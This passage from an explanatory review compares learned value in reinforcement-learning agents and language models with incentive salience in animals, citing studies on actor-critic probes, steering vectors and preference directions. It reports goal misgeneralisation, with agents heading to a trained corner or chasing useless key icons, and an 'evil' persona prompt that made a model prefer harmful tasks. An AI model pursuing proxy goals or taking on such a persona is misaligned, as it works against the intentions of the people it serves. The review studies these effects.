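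*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examined what the actor and critic encode in the situations they trained on. Its example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs only to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. An ideal critic needs to encode how many parts are left, because each is a chance to earn more reward. The agent could not determine from the value alone whether the part in front of it was faulty.

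Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on a suite of 16 games, either with one network that served both parts or with separate networks. They then estimated how much information each network's internal representation carried. For PPO, separating the two had these effects, relative to the shared network:

| Information about… | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
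| future reward | +37% | +41% |
| which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of the table shows the specialisation expected from the assembly-line example. The exception is future reward. The actor's representation also became more informative about it, even though the actor was not trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the game screens the agent encountered. With a separate critic, the agent tended to reach screens that contained more information about future reward, and the actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before.

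A probe could therefore decode value from a policy that does not need it, because the information is already in the policy's input. The same caution applies to the value neurons of Xu and colleagues, since some questions are visibly harder than others. Garcin and colleagues measured information without altering it, so they cannot say how much of the value information the actor used. They do show that an actor and critic with separate stores usually use different features, so such an agent usually fails one of the conditions for looking identical from outside.

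### Moving the target

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) later studied one of these networks in detail. The network was trained on 100,000 different mazes, with the cheese placed at random within the top-right five-by-five region and a reward of 10 for reaching it. The researchers could change where the agent headed by editing the network's internal activity, without moving the cheese on the screen.

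This edit altered something that guides behaviour without retraining, but it did so by changing where the target seemed to be. Moving a rat's lever to another wall would also redirect the rat, but it would not show whether the rat approached the lever because of V, a separate attraction or a plan. To help answer that question, an edit would have to leave the target in place and change how strongly it attracted the agent.

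*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring attraction, though only through choices. Agents learned to pursue an object with certain features and then had to choose between unfamiliar combinations of features. Some features of the training goal influenced their choices more than others. When a second stage of training introduced a new goal, the agents kept their preference for features of the first goal that the second one lacked.

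When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they formed a much weaker preference for the new goal's other feature than they otherwise would have. This looks like blocking, with the shared feature already predicting the reward. Prediction error could also explain why old preferences persisted, because a feature that never appears without its reward produces no negative error. However, the paper relates the findings to known effects in neural networks, in which dominant features suppress the learning of others, and those effects do not depend on a prediction error. The preferences were also inferred from behaviour, so they cannot show whether the network stored values or only tendencies to approach.

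Other work has tried to prevent these mistakes. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still misgeneralised, but that they were more robust when training concentrated on environments where they fell furthest short of the best achievable result. Such methods can correct what an agent pursues without showing which quantity inside it was wrong.

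### Preferences that change with the prompt

Salt-depleted rats approached a lever they had previously avoided, before tasting any salt while depleted. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in language models. The researchers offered a model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it completed, and used these choices to fit a preference score for each of thousands of tasks. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activity as it read the tasks. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted scores was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for a larger Qwen model.

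The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activity that predicts its choices and can also control them. In Gemma, the researchers added a small amount of this direction while the model read one task and subtracted the same amount while it read the other. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

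Instructions such as "you adore cheese" changed Gemma's choices and the probe's readings together, with a correlation of about 0.95 for the tasks concerned. A prompt that gave Gemma an evil character had a larger effect. The probe normally scored harmless tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones, but with the evil character it scored harmful tasks 1.2 points higher. Another probe, fitted to a separate program that only encodes text, still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the reversal in Gemma was probably not just a response to the words in the conversation.

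No training took place between the two readings, so the evaluation must depend on the present context as well as on stored weights. This fits the idea that incentive salience is a learned value adjusted to the present state. However, the description of a cheese task mentions the reward itself, unlike the metal lever in the salt experiment, which has nothing salty about it. Gilg and colleagues changed the value of a described reward but did not test whether the value of a cue for that reward also changed. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may reflect something broader than preference.

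### A good or bad outcome, announced in advance

The experiment closest to conditioning came from research on a possible "functional welfare" signal, an estimate of how well things are going relative to a system's goals. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes language models trained in mazes whose symbols had no prior emotional meaning. The researchers extracted one direction from rewarded routes and one from punished routes, and the two were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction during unrelated tasks produced refusals, uncertainty and negative self-reports. It also had these effects in models without maze training, so reinforcement learning apparently used a distinction between good and bad that the models already had.

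*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a direction represents. A language model moved through a text maze until an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth either 15 or −15 points. In half the runs, a sentence three moves earlier announced where the wind would take it. The announcement is a cue much like the tone in a Pavlovian experiment, since the outcome follows regardless of what the agent does.

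The researchers defined a direction as the average difference in activity between good and bad outcomes. In the model before maze training, adding a natural amount of it to runs without an announcement changed 3.8% of actions, while random directions changed at most 1%. Real announcements had much larger effects, with a bad one changing about 41% of the moves before the wind and a good one about 24%. When the researchers removed the direction from announced runs, the difference between behaviour after good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. Adding the direction showed that it could influence the model's actions, but only removing it showed that the model's normal response to the cue did not depend much on it at that point in the network.

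Li and colleagues then trained the model in the maze with reinforcement learning and repeated the tests:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the success in predicting remaining reward | 3% | 38% |
| Difference in actions after good and bad announcements | 0.239 | 0.113 |
| Reduction in that difference when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |

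After training, the direction carried much more information about future reward, and the response to the cue depended on it more. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can tie a value-like quantity in a language model to its response to a cue, and it supports the view that learned value itself drives the agent's behavior. But removing the direction left four-fifths of the response, which was already less than half its original size. The researchers altered only the activity at the current token, so the model could have recovered the announcement from earlier tokens. The result also comes from a single training run, and a second run with smaller batches raised the direction's share of the prediction to only 9%.

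The direction does not behave like a pure V or a pure δ. After an announced outcome, the error should be 0 for good and bad alike, so a signal of δ should distinguish them better when the outcome was a surprise. But Li and colleagues found that good and bad outcomes were easier to tell apart after an announcement, even when the model read its exact change in score. V does not fit well either, because points that have already arrived are no longer part of future reward. Replacing the old announcement with its opposite slightly reversed the difference between good and bad outcomes one move after the wind, while replacing the report of where the agent had landed reduced it by only 18%. After maze training, the announcement's effect was smaller, at 70%.

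### Tests of attraction to a cue

The cue in Li and colleagues' maze was a sentence, so the agent could not approach it, and changing its moves might have been a sensible use of the information. Most of the other measurements are further from incentive salience:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Decoded or altered | Account of incentive salience it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Expected success and changes in it | Both decoded, value neurons also altered | Learned value, weakly |
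| Demircan and colleagues | Action values and errors within a prompt | Both decoded, an error feature also altered | Learned value |
| Langosco and colleagues | Critic's output and the agent's actions | Critic read directly, game altered | A second store trained by δ |
| Garcin and colleagues | Information in actor and critic | Decoded | A second store trained by δ |
| *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* | Location of the target | Altered | None directly |
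| *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* | Choices between objects | Neither | Learned value or a second store |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference between tasks | Decoded and altered | Learned value adjusted to present state |
| *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* | Good and bad outcomes | Decoded and altered | Learned value, weakly |
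| Li and colleagues | Good and bad outcomes, after a cue | Decoded and altered | Learned value |

No published study appears to have tested a trained deep network for sign-tracking, or for revaluation of a cue that only precedes a reward. Researchers have instead built Pavlovian tendencies into agents. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, describes an agent designed so that a Pavlovian value biases its choice of actions. Such an agent can show that the mechanism is useful for navigation, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

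An incidental observation by Langosco and colleagues looks a little like sign-tracking. They trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, including those it could not use. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Reaching these pictures could earn it nothing, much as gnawing a lever earns a sign-tracking rat nothing. However, the agent had needed keys to earn reward throughout training, whereas the rat has never needed to touch the lever. The agent was therefore probably repeating a useful action on something that looked like a key.

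A proper test could combine existing methods. Researchers could train an agent in an environment where a blue square always precedes food and a red square always precedes water, regardless of where the agent goes. They would fit one probe to future reward and another to the agent's tendency to approach each square. They would then change the agent's need for water and check whether either probe's output changes at the red square before the agent encounters water in its new state. Altering each quantity separately would show whether the agent can predict a reward without approaching its cue, or approach the cue without predicting more reward.
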